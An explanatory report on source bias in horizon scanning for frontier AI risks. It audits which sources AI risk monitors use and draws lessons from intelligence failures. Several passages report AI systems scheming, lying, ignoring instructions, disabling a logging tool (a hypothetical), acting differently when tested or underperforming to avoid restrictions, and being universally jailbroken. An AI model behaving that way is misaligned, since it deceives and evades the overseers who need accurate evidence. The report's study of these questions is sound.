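# Source Bias in Horizon Scanning for Frontier AI Risks

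## What is horizon scanning for AI risks, and what is source bias?

Horizon scanning is the systematic search of information sources for early signs of threats and opportunities. Governments, companies and research groups use it to watch for new diseases, invasive species, emerging technologies and conflicts, often before anyone knows how serious they will become. Some now apply it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, including unreleased ones. A monitoring body is any organisation that regularly gathers and assesses evidence about AI risks, such as a ministry, think tank or university group.

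*Models of Horizon Scanning* (Cuhls, Erdmann and colleagues, 2015), a study for the European Commission, defines horizon scanning broadly enough to include issues at the margins of current thinking that challenge old assumptions. *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* (Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, 2024) compares it to intelligence gathering. In their account, a scan retrieves, sorts and to some extent ranks information, while decisions about which issues to act on typically come later and need other tools.

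Horizon scanners work with little evidence almost by definition, since a well-documented issue is no longer on the horizon. Their results therefore depend unusually heavily on which sources they search. Source bias is a systematic error in a risk picture that comes from the choice of sources rather than from how they are read. For example, someone who read every AI company's safety reports with perfect care, but read nothing else, would miss any problem that no company had reported.

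### The steps of a scan

A scan starts with scoping, when the organisers fix the guiding question, the breadth of the field, how far ahead to look, who takes part and who will use the results. In pilot scanning, the US Forest Service found the topic "natural resources and the environment" unmanageable and narrowed it to "forests". The organisers of an AI scan face the same kind of choice, for example between covering all harms from AI and covering only the misuse of AI in biology over the next three years.

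The next step is to gather information, either by hand or with software. People can read papers and news, go to conferences and ask colleagues. This is slow, and the searcher's habits can bias the results, but it can turn up unpublished research and material that obvious keywords would miss. Software can search far more material, and more systematically, though people usually still have to screen the results.

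The scanners then sort the material. They tag each item by relevance, credibility and type of source, and group items on the same issue. They tend to find new search terms at this stage and go back to gather more material.

Many groups prioritise issues using some version of the Delphi method, in which experts score issues anonymously, discuss them and score them again. Wintle and colleagues describe its use in an annual scan for nature conservation. About 25 experts each submit two to five short summaries of candidate issues. Everyone scores the whole set for novelty, plausibility and potential impact, which yields a shortlist about twice as long as the final list. Each participant then investigates around five shortlisted issues, usually outside their own specialty, on the theory that outsiders have fewer preconceptions. After a workshop, participants individually score the issues again,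 and the top 15 are published.

The last step is using the output, and Wintle and colleagues describe a good example from Australia. An online biosecurity system there found a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm, which had bought used equipment from a diseased farm in France. Further searching showed that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad. The Australian government responded by decontaminating all used aquaculture equipment on arrival. Few scans have effects this easy to trace, and people have rarely scored old scans against what happened.

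Cuhls and colleagues divide the process more finely, into eight steps, with source selection third, before any searching begins. Every later step works only with material from the selected sources, so even a careful panel cannot rank an issue that those sources don't cover.

Scans also differ in purpose. Exploratory scanning looks for new issues by searching widely for the first signals of change. Issue-centred scanning follows issues already identified and looks for further signals that confirm or refute that they are emerging.

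In an exploratory scan, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, Teran (2026) surveyed where AI meets the life sciences for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit. The scan combined published studies with interviews with 21 experts and looked about three years ahead. The experts could raise anything they thought important within that field. The emerging issues section of the spring 2026 follow-up, *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, includes a point few people would have thought to search for: scientists now use language models less for autonomous research than as thinking partners that help them digest the literature and ask better experimental questions.

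Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) used issue-centred scanning in *Scheming in the wild*. They started from a known worry, scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers or users do not share. From October 2025 to March 2026 they collected 3,391,950 posts from the social network X that matched a set of search terms. A cheap language model filtered out about 95% of them, leaving 183,420. A stronger model scored those for evidence of scheming or related behaviour, on a scale up to 9, and 895 reached the threshold of 5. Merging reports of the same event left 698 incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a broadly similar method, borrowed from intelligence agencies, of watching for agreed warning signs of a specified danger.

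### Ansoff's three filters

Igor Ansoff, a management theorist who wrote on the subject in the 1970s and 1980s, studied why long-range planning failed companies whose surroundings were changing fast. The worry was strategic surprise, a major development that catches decision-makers unprepared, whether or not some warning existed. Ansoff argued that a weak signal, a barely perceptible sign of a coming change, has to get through three filters before an organisation acts on it. Ilmola and Kuusi (2006), in *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight*, set them out in order:

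- The surveillance filter consists of the methods and techniques by which the organisation acquires information. A signal that these do not pick up never arrives.
- The mentality filter consists of the mental models that people use to make sense of what has arrived. They tend to discard what does not fit.
- The power filter is at work when a signal threatens someone's position. Managers who would lose importance if it were true try to neglect or delay it.

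Suppose an engineer at an AI company sees a model switch off a logging tool during an internal task. If the national monitoring body reads only public documents, the surveillance filter blocks the signal. If the body hears of it, an analyst who believes models do not behave this way may file it as a software bug, which is the mentality filter. If the analyst takes it seriously, a director who has just assured a minister that the company is safe may withhold the analyst's memo.

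Source bias is part of the surveillance filter, which also covers search and analysis techniques. The usual remedies work on the other two filters. Anonymous scoring and diverse panels, for example, are mostly meant to stop people from dismissing a signal they have already seen. They address a real problem, since Wintle and colleagues found that participants in their scans drifted towards well-known issues even when the aim was to find new ones. But even an open-minded panel can't consider a report that nobody collected, unless one of its members happens to know what was in it.

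The filters interact. People choose sources partly based on what they already believe, so an organization convinced that danger will show up first in test scores will invest in collecting test scores. Adding sources is not enough either. Ilmola-Sheppard and Kuusi point out in *Information filters as one of the means of managing strategic fit* that taking in a wider range of information does not guarantee a broader view, because someone has to observe what comes in.

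Automating the scanning does not obviously help. In *Revisiting Ansoff's weak signal theory*, a doctoral thesis based on case studies and expert interviews, Venugopal (2025) concluded that the filters remain when machines do the scanning, and that machines seemed to amplify them. Experts tended to learn little new from the output, though novices got more out of it. The study was small and qualitative, and models have improved since, but better models that scan the open web are still limited to what is available there.

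Wintle and colleagues name three limits of online scanning. First, it can find only what someone has already posted, which may happen after a delay. Second, much useful content is closed because it sits behind paywalls or on internal networks, or because its owners withhold it as commercially, politically or personally sensitive. Third, most search methods depend on the right keywords, so searchers must already have some idea of what they are looking for.

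All three apply to AI. A model that a company uses only internally leaves no public trace until somebody mentions it. On closed material, Teran notes that the drug-discovery companies Nabla and Isomorphic Labs give outsiders no access to their latest models, which may prevent some misuse but also makes it harder to see what the models can do. Shaffer Shane and colleagues partly addressed the keyword problem by searching for expressions of shock, surprise and fear as well as terms for scheming itself, so that they could also find posts by users who had never heard the word "scheming". Their search would still miss users whom the AI had successfully deceived, because those users would have noticed nothing to post about.

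### Five ways a source can mislead

A source may not cover a risk at all. Public databases of AI incidents draw heavily on news stories, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that this favours events that are novel, emotive or deadly over technical ones in which nobody died. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how to identify risks systematically, including those without precedent, when incident databases are unrepresentative. Even a representative database would contain no cases of an unprecedented risk, because it records only past events.

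The owner of a source may have an interest in what it contains. This is true of public authorities as well as companies. Wintle and colleagues give the example of authorities who might delay disclosing a suspected oyster virus because the news would hurt trade. In AI the standard example is the system card, a developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic wrote in one that its own safeguards made catastrophic biological risk from the model "very low but not negligible". That may well be right, since an interest does not make a statement false. Readers who know about the interest can allow for it when they judge what a company reports, but it is much harder to allow for findings the company left out.

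Sources can also repeat one another. In August 2026 an incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, logged an entry titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. It covers more than 300 cases in July in which AI systems escaped user control, lied or ignored instructions, nearly double the figure for June. The count came from another project, the Loss of Control Observatory, and reached the OECD's monitor through a news article. Anyone who consulted all three would be reading the same count three times. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale and had to check 14 viral incidents by hand to make sure each was counted only once.

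Accurate information can also arrive too late to use. An emergency response might need the facts within hours, but reports can take days, weeks or months to enter an incident database, and the EU's AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident. Scans also go out of date quickly. Teran's spring 2026 edition, which closed at the start of April, described progress as steady and incremental. Within about three weeks, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, so Teran had to append a section headed "Step-Changes in Frontier LLM Capabilities".

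The last fault is that some sources change because somebody is watching them. An AI model under test may respond to the test. Shaffer Shane and colleagues review experiments in which models changed their behaviour when the prompt hinted at an evaluation, and others in which models performed worse when a high score would have made their future deployment less likely. People react too, and a company that knows which measurements a regulator follows has a reason to improve those measurements, whether or not the underlying risk falls.

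A source can have several of these faults, and each needs a different remedy. More documents of the same type will not fill a gap in coverage, and if they repeat one another, they will make the reader more confident without adding information. Getting information sooner does not correct for the interests of the source's owner. It is therefore more useful to ask which faults a source has than whether it is "reliable".

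### Six types of source

A monitoring body that wants to know about frontier AI can draw on six broad types of source.

| Source type | What it contains | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Company publications | System cards, risk reports, announcements | AI developers |
| Benchmarks | Models' scores on fixed sets of tasks | Researchers, testing organisations, AI developers |
| Public discussion | News, social media posts, surveys of expert opinion | Journalists, users, researchers |
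| Insiders | First-hand accounts of what happens inside a company | Employees, and outside assessors whom a company lets in |
| Procurement and infrastructure records | Contracts, chip sales, data-centre building and power use | Governments, suppliers, utilities |
| Incident reports | Events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or acted against its operator's intent | Users, developers, public databases |

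These types of sources overlap. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compiled a set of incident reports from public discussion, and an insider's account becomes part of public discussion once a newspaper prints it.

Critics say AI risk monitoring relies too heavily on company publications, benchmarks and public discussion, and neglects other sources. Teran's late section on the two new models is an example. Its evidence on biological risk consists largely of benchmark results, including one from a benchmark Anthropic published, and the companies' own risk classifications. The section also includes a doubt from SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, about how well GPT-5.5's safeguards would resist circumvention, though this too came through a system card.

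Monitoring might end up this way without anyone intending it. Company publications, benchmark scores and public discussion are mostly online, free and searchable, so a body that scans the web will collect them by default. Most of what insiders know isn't available this way, and contracts and incident logs are often closed too. Whether this distorts the body's picture of the risk depends on what the neglected sources contain. If they would only confirm what the companies publish, leaving them out does little more than reduce confidence in that picture. The charge of source bias has force if they would show something different and the difference tends to run in one direction.

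## Which sources do today's AI risk monitors use?

Monitoring bodies usually describe their methods, and some publish long reference lists, so outsiders can check whether these monitors rely on company publications, benchmarks and public discussion. Six monitors make a reasonable sample for this check: two broad international reviews, a government institute that tests models, and three projects with narrower questions.

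### Six monitors and their sources

The broadest monitor is a series of reviews that governments launched at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. In the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed what general-purpose AI can do, what new risks it poses and how people can manage them. They used evidence published before December 2025, which they call uneven. The evidence is solid for harms such as AI-generated media, but for risks from future capabilities it consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Reviewers from 18 industry organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, commented on a draft. They presumably have knowledge that isn't public, which a review of published evidence cannot cite.

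The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published a similar review, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which also rates how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. The review's evidence on risk comes from academic and industry safety tests, statistics on publicly recorded incidents, and expert assessments. Its contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and the AI developer MiniMax.

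The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that publishes the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, mostly produces its own evidence. Since November 2023 it has tested the capabilities and safeguards of more than 30 models. Some of the tests use question sets that the institute wrote and keeps private. An accompanying post, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, also mentions randomised trials, a survey of 2,028 people in the UK and posts from a Reddit forum for users of a companion app. Some companies let the institute test models before release, which gives it some insider access.

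The other three are narrower in scope. In *A Critical Moment for AIxBio Safety and Security*, Teran compares the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biology scan, which draws on published research and expert interviews, to a weather forecast. Every six months, the scan is meant to show where the technology is heading, up to about five years ahead, so that others can base risk assessments on it. The OECD's incident monitor uses news reports to cover what has already gone wrong.

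SaferAI, a nonprofit, uses the narrowest range of sources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) rates only the policies in which 12 companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. An earlier round of ratings used all public documents, including system cards. The researchers dropped the other documents partly because some companies publish far more than others, which could have favoured the larger ones. The new ratings compare companies' promises more fairly, but they don't measure whether the companies keep them. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

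A dash in the table means there was no sign of that source type in the monitor's description of its methods or, for the International AI Safety Report, in its first 307 references.

| Monitor | Company publications | Benchmarks | Public discussion | Insiders | Procurement and infrastructure | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, International AI Safety Report | Main | Main | Some | – | Some | Some |
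| World Internet Conference | Some | Main | Some | – | – | Main |
| AI Security Institute, Trends Report | – | Main, mostly its own tests | Some | Some, through early access to models | – | – |
| Teran, AIxBio Horizon Scan | Some | Some | Main | Possibly, in interviews | – | – |
| Stelling and colleagues, company ratings | Only source | – | – | – | – | – |
| OECD incident monitor | – | – | Main | – | – | Main, found through news |

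The critics' description of these monitors is largely accurate. None of the six lists employees' disclosures or government contracts among its sources. However, three of the six monitors use incident reports, which is more than the critics suggest. Several also rely heavily on ordinary academic research, which doesn't clearly fit any of the six source types.

### Counting references

The International AI Safety Report lists 1,451 references, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a briefing of the same name by the think tank BISI. In the report, Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk on any work that an AI company published, or whose authors mostly work for one. Entries 1 to 281 belong to the chapter on capabilities, and 92 of them, or 33%, have an asterisk. A single table of example products, where it is hard to avoid citing the developer, accounts for 31 of those 92.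 Without that table, the share falls to 25%.

The asterisks are not fully reliable. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model appears twice, once as a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) with an asterisk and once as a *Nature* article without one. The paper on AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structure of molecules, also has no asterisk. The count therefore probably understates the share of industry work somewhat.

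A rough classification of every tenth entry from 10 to 300, by title, authors and publisher, gives 9 company publications, 4 benchmarks or studies of benchmark results, 2 works on computing infrastructure, 1 news story, and 14 other pieces of research or policy writing. None is an insider's account or an incident report. Thirty entries is a small sample, and some would fit in more than one group.

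The neglected types occasionally appear elsewhere in the first 307 entries, which include two incident databases and a handful of works on data centres and electricity. The closest thing to insider testimony is a set of interviews by the research group Epoch AI with AI researchers about automating AI research.

The mix of sources also depends heavily on the topic. Only two of the first 26 references on AI-generated content and crime have asterisks, and one of those, on a British survey about deepfakes, looks like a mistake. Most of the evidence on this topic comes from academics, with some from police. This makes sense because a victim or a police officer can describe a deepfake scam without the developer's help, whereas almost nobody outside a company can observe what its unreleased model can do. Horizon scanners are therefore likely to depend on companies most for evidence about the newest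 capabilities, which they most want to know about.

Bengio and colleagues rely partly on information from AI companies for two of the main developments they report. Their evidence that state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks includes security analyses by AI companies. Concern about biological weapons rose in 2025 partly because several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make such weapons.

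Two published studies are relevant to the wider evidence base, although neither examines monitoring bodies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that 9% of papers at top AI conferences in 2022 acknowledged direct industry funding, down from 11% in 2020. That is far below the industry share in the capabilities chapter, but the measures differ. The study counted acknowledged funding, not authors' employers, and covered AI research in general. It also missed major technical reports that companies released outside conferences, such as the one on Meta's LLaMA model. As its title indicates, industry-funded papers attract more citations, so a monitor that follows citations will probably encounter them more often than their numbers suggest.

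*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined the evidence people cite in comments on proposed AI rules. Preprints made up 1,867 of 4,451 citations to research articles (41.9%), and businesses did not differ significantly from other commenters once the analysis adjusted for comment length. Of 921 distinct preprints, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and that share should rise because recent preprints have had less time to be published. Using preprints is sensible for a horizon scanner, since waiting for peer review could take months, but it means accepting a good deal of evidence before independent reviewers have checked it.

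### Shared suppliers

Monitors that look independent often get their data from the same few sources. Epoch AI, which compiles data on models and computing power, accounts for 20 of the 281 references in the International AI Safety Report's capabilities chapter. The World Internet Conference also takes capability figures from Epoch AI, as well as from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The conference's chart of the length of tasks AI agents can complete uses data from METR, a nonprofit evaluator that the International AI Safety Report also cites.

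The World Internet Conference also cites the International AI Safety Report itself. For general progress, it relies on the AI Index, Stanford University's annual review of the field, which the Conference describes as bringing together many public benchmarks and evaluations. An upward trend in all three publications may therefore rest on largely the same measurements.

Some of the contributors are also the same. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI was a chapter lead on the International AI Safety Report, co-wrote the company ratings and is listed as a contributor to the World Internet Conference's review. This overlap is normal in a small field and probably improves the work, but it makes agreement among the three weaker confirmation than it would be if they had separate contributors.

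### How companies look for risks

Much of the evidence starts with companies, which mostly check a short list of risks. Stelling and colleagues found that 9 of the 12 companies monitor between two and four risk areas, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The median score for identifying risks was 16%. Every company scored 10% or less on processes for finding risks that nobody had listed in advance.

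These scores are imperfect. The criteria come partly from aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, and a company may do more than it writes down. SaferAI had also helped with the framework of one company it rated, G42, which came third. Still, some gaps are clear. Cohere explicitly excluded the risk of AI acting autonomously or copying itself because it considered studies of that risk's likelihood methodologically immature. Applied consistently, that rule would exclude most weak signals, which are weak because the evidence for them is immature.

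*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that many company frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and how it tends to behave. They give less systematic attention to how people will deploy it, including who gets access and what other systems they connect it to. Risk management standards for AI recommend also using market data, incident reports, usability studies and interviews with experts inside and outside the company. Data on where people use frontier models remains limited, and researchers often have to reconstruct it from voluntary reports, surveys and public registries.

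A monitoring body that relies on company publications takes on the companies' interests and their choice of what to look for. Its staff may mostly be following up dangers that companies have already chosen, while believing that they are scanning widely for new ones.

### What officials may know

This section covers published work, but official monitors see more than they publish. Until December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute did more monitoring than its publications showed. It had published some results, including those from tests of four language models, but had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It had also run several tests before models were released and begun joint work with its American counterpart. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) describes the December 2025 Trends Report, which followed two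 years of testing, as the institute's first public overview of how the most advanced systems are evolving.

Even the public version contains only a selection of aggregated results. According to the companion post, the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. Finding one for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort for one model as for another released six months earlier. The post does not name either model, so a foreign regulator or a business choosing between the two could not learn from it which developer had the stronger safeguards, although the institute's staff know.

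The AI Security Institute's reporting has become more specific. In spring 2026 it published cyber test results that named OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it reported that the model was the second to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish.

Confidential testing weakens the charge but does not fully answer it. It makes officials less dependent on a company's own account, and developers cannot easily train a model on questions they have never seen. But monitors already have more evidence from testing than from any other source. Nothing in the institute's public material indicates that it systematically collects employees' reports or procurement records. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites research suggesting that tests limited to a model's outputs miss risks that deeper access would reveal. Before release, an institute without legal powers to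 demand access can test only what a company chooses to hand over.

Most countries probably have much less evidence to draw on. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. Some governments may have gathered such evidence through intelligence agencies or private conversations, but few seem to have a regular channel for it.

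Outsiders can't tell how much confidential evidence exists, or whether it would make the risk look larger or smaller. A public reference list shows only what the writers chose to cite. A private conversation with an engineer might have shaped a judgement that cites only a system card, and a long list of cited sources might have had no influence on anyone's view. Most legislators, journalists and researchers have only the public record to go on, as do governments without a testing institute. A skew in that record would affect their decisions even if officials in London or Washington had seen more evidence.

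## What did investigations of intelligence failures find about skewed sources?

Outsiders can't check whether AI monitors would judge the risk differently with other sources, because nobody has compared the monitors' files with what later turned out to be true. Investigators have done this for intelligence agencies several times. After a serious failure, governments often order a postmortem, an investigation of why it happened. The investigators can usually see what an agency believed and what it had collected, and sometimes what it never looked for. (Collection is the intelligence term for gathering information, as distinct from analysing it.)

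In most of the cases below, which come from Iran, India, Iraq and Israel, an agency missed a danger. American agencies missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, and in 2002 they reported one that did not exist.

### Iran, 1978

According to an American intelligence summary from November 1977, the Shah of Iran, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, faced no serious domestic threat and had an excellent chance of ruling into the next decade. Serious protests broke out two months later. The CIA still concluded in an August 1978 study that Iran was not even in a "prerevolutionary" situation (Balzer, 2019, *Policy, Perception, and Misperception*). The Shah left the country in January 1979, and by mid-February Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the religious opposition, had taken power.

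The CIA asked Robert Jervis, an outside political scientist, to work with the analyst John Devlin to find out what had gone wrong in its analysis of Iran. *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis* (Devlin and Jervis, 1979) found that the analysts knew very little about anyone outside the Iranian elite. Most political reporting came from the embassy in Tehran, which had a narrow range of contacts. When American officials did meet opponents of the Shah, they nearly always met members of the Westernised elite, many of whom shared Western views about the role of religion in society. Nobody had asked ordinary protesters about their grievances. The analysts also did not know what Khomeini was saying in the recorded messages that circulated in Iran.

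This was partly Washington's choice. The United States had for some time accepted the Shah's demand that American intelligence have no contact with the opposition, according to Byrne (2019), in *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution*. The Shah apparently remembered the CIA's part in coups, including the one that had restored him to power in 1953. A memo in the CIA's declassified files records that long-term ties with SAVAK, the Shah's security service, heavily influenced American views and intelligence. Some American information about Iran therefore came from people whose job was to suppress the opposition.

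Few people could have noticed the gap. The CIA had two analysts on Iranian politics and two on the economy, according to *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a Wall Street Journal review of a book in which Jervis returned to the case. Devlin and Jervis pointed out that the agency's priorities were circular. It paid little attention to Iran's domestic politics because the regime seemed stable, and the regime seemed stable partly because nobody was collecting information from the people who might have said otherwise.

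The best evidence that narrow contacts mattered is that American consulates in other Iranian cities generally sent gloomier reports than the embassy did. Consular staff dealt every day with people from many parts of Iranian society, while embassy staff mostly met the elite. Devlin and Jervis offer this as only one possible explanation. The consuls may have been more pessimistic to begin with, lived in more rebellious cities or been less influenced by American policy. In any case, the embassy knew that the consul in Tabriz was alarmed and told Washington it disagreed.

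Better contacts might not have been enough. Devlin and Jervis put most of the blame on beliefs that analysts held before the crisis. Analysts believed, for example, that the Shah would use force if the unrest became serious, so his restraint reassured them. But he would presumably order a crackdown only once the crisis was severe, so the lack of one was almost no evidence of whether a crisis was developing. He held back even after the crisis became severe.

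The analysts also had evidence that they barely used. Merchants repeatedly closed the bazaars, which had not happened for over a decade. Unarmed crowds kept returning to streets where soldiers had shot people, suggesting intense hatred of the regime. But the news arrived bit by bit, and the analysts spent much of their time on short articles about the latest events. Devlin and Jervis imagine an analyst who fell into a coma in autumn 1977 and woke up the following summer. This person would have been amazed by the opposition's success, unlike colleagues who had read every cable as it came in.

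A House of Representatives subcommittee was harsher about the sources. In its 1979 report, summarised in Kitchens's *Crisis and Intelligence*, it judged both collection and analysis weak. It thought the critical weakness in collection was the lack of widespread contact with Iranians of different persuasions. It also concluded that policymakers' confidence in the Shah had inhibited collection and left them with little interest in bad news. One analyst told the subcommittee, "Until recently, you couldn't give away intelligence on Iran," according to UPI's *Pointing the Finger* (1979).

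### India, 1998

India's nuclear tests of May 1998 surprised the United States, although the Hindu nationalist BJP had promised in its election manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons" (Best 1998, *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for Congress). After the BJP took office in March, senior American officials told the new government that they opposed testing. Indian leaders replied that they were reviewing the country's security policies and were unlikely to act hastily.

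American intelligence had done much better in late 1995, when it detected preparations for nuclear tests at India's Pokharan site. American diplomats confronted the Indian government, and many observers credit their protest with stopping the tests. But the protest may also have shown India what American agencies could see.

Before its 1998 nuclear tests, India took great care to avoid preparations that satellites could easily detect, and only a small circle of ministers and officials seems to have known the plan. American agencies checked the Pokharan test site regularly but not constantly. They learned of the tests when India announced them.

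David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, led a ten-day review. His report remained secret, but he described its main conclusions to the press. The agencies collected more satellite imagery than their staff could read, which left "an awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor". Jeremiah also thought that American human intelligence, which comes from people with access to hidden information, was seriously limited in general, not only on India. He recommended that the agencies coordinate collection better, consult outside experts more systematically and bring in people who would encourage contrary hypotheses.

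Outside experts might not have helped much in this case. Best quotes a respected scholar who wrote after the election that the BJP was unlikely to antagonise the United States "by going openly nuclear". Like many government analysts, this scholar apparently assumed that India would not do something with such serious consequences for itself.

The most informative document about India's intentions was arguably the manifesto, which anyone could read, so the case does not show that secret sources are better than public ones. But the manifesto was weak evidence on its own, because every major Indian party wanted to keep the nuclear option open and it gave no date. The agencies needed a second source to learn when a test was coming. The source they relied on most had become less useful, probably in part because they had used it so successfully in 1995.

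### Iraq, 1990 and 2002

In November 1990 American agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. Their analysts had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme, and the agencies took this as evidence that there was little to find. After the Gulf War, defectors and other sources revealed that Iraq had been pursuing a wide range of methods for enriching uranium and had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone expected.

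They were determined not to make that mistake again. In October 2002 they jointly judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and probably had chemical ones. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Investigators then found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and no substantial chemical or biological stockpiles.

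*Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the 2005 report by the presidential commission that Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman led, traces the error about Iraq's nuclear programme mainly to high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy in large numbers in 2001. The CIA concluded that the tubes were probably for centrifuges, which spin at very high speed to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for rockets. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996.

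Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory showed that centrifuges made from the tubes could enrich uranium, but not well. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of them to produce material for one bomb a year. Some of the arguments for the CIA's view were much weaker than this technical evidence. The National Intelligence Estimate cited the price of up to $17.50 per tube as a sign that the purchase was a high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for a tube with less exacting specifications.

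In this case the agencies mostly had the facts they needed, or could easily have obtained them. The army's experts on conventional weapons thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident that they were for centrifuges. But the army's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rockets, although the Department of Energy had circulated them the year before. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the CIA refused because it had already reached its conclusion about the tubes.

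Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, but the CIA treated this explanation as a cover story. The commission complained that analysts had built a theory that was almost impossible to disprove. The Department of Energy rejected the argument about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on other evidence, such as Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and reports that the country was seeking uranium from Africa. The agencies later found that the reports about uranium from Niger were based on forged documents.

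The judgement on biological weapons had a worse problem with its sources. Virtually all the information about Iraq's alleged mobile weapons laboratories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The Defense Department failed to vet him properly, and CIA analysts gave his stories too much weight because they fitted what the analysts already believed. Serious doubts about him emerged within the agencies after October 2002, but nobody passed them on to Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was trying to remove questionable material from his speech to the UN Security Council.

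Claims from another fabricator besides Curveball appeared in both the National Intelligence Estimate and Powell's speech, although officials had discredited this source almost a year before the speech. The agencies had no uniform rule requiring them to recall or correct reports from a source who turned out to be lying.

The commission also found a problem with the President's Daily Brief, the short articles that the president receives each morning. Repeated articles on the same topic seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from one source and so added no evidence, and busy readers could not easily tell when this was the case.

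The commission called the nuclear error above all a failure of analysis. It also criticised collection, because the agencies had gathered very little about Iraq's weapons programmes even though the country had been a high-priority target for years.

### Israel, 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, invaded southern Israel and killed about 1,200 people. For a decade or more, Israel's military and political leaders had believed that Hamas was deterred and no longer wanted a large war. The Jerusalem Post reported the findings of the military's own investigations into why its intelligence service gave no proper warning.

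By 2023 Israel was relying heavily on electronic surveillance of Gaza. In 2012 the government had stopped the army's human-source unit from working there and left the job to the Shin Bet, the domestic security agency. Some intelligence sources told the Post that by 2023 the Shin Bet had lost most of its informants as Hamas cracked down on disloyal members. Others said it still had plenty and that they could not explain why none of them gave a warning. Hamas left misleading signs in the channels that Israel monitored and communicated its real plans by more old-fashioned methods.

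Hamas had nearly launched a mass invasion three times before, in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023. Israeli military intelligence learned this only during the war, from captured documents and prisoners.

Some people who were right about the threat lost credibility before Hamas attacked. In March 2022, Israeli military intelligence obtained a copy of Hamas's invasion plan, which largely matched the eventual attack. V., a non-commissioned officer in the signals intelligence unit, began warning that Hamas might carry it out. When no invasion came, most colleagues concluded that V. was being overly dramatic. The warnings were also easier to dismiss because V.'s unit was supposed to collect intelligence and leave the analysis to others.

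In April 2023 the intelligence service warned of possible danger. Hamas did not attack, so officers wrote off the warning as a false alarm and a waste of resources, but they now know that Hamas came close to attacking that month. An organisation that can't detect near misses is likely to count some of its best warnings as mistakes, and then to put less trust in the people who gave them.

The army was also wrong about how badly it had hurt Hamas. After fighting in May 2021, it believed it had destroyed 100 kilometres of tunnels, which it thought was a large part of the network. It had actually destroyed 25 kilometres out of about 500.

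A committee of military experts led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, reviewed 25 of the Israeli military's investigations and interviewed about 80 officials. According to Israel National News, the committee found that military units already had high-quality information, which could have led to an alert and a significant response if analysts had handled it professionally. It therefore concluded that the surprise did not result from a lack of intelligence.

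### Were the sources really to blame?

Turgeman's committee took a familiar side in an old dispute. Roberta Wohlstetter argued in a 1962 study of Pearl Harbor that American officials had received many signs of the coming Japanese attack but could not pick them out from a mass of irrelevant and contradictory material. Richard Betts, who argued that intelligence failures are inevitable, wrote in a passage quoted by Kitchens that collectors seldom make the crucial mistakes, analysts occasionally do, and the decision-makers who use the intelligence make them most often.

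If this is right, adding sources could even do harm. Kitchens gives the example of the Tet Offensive of January 1968, when communist forces attacked more than a hundred South Vietnamese cities and towns. American officials had received reports that mentioned many of the targets, but they had also received so much other material, much of it fragmentary or conflicting, that the warnings lost their force.

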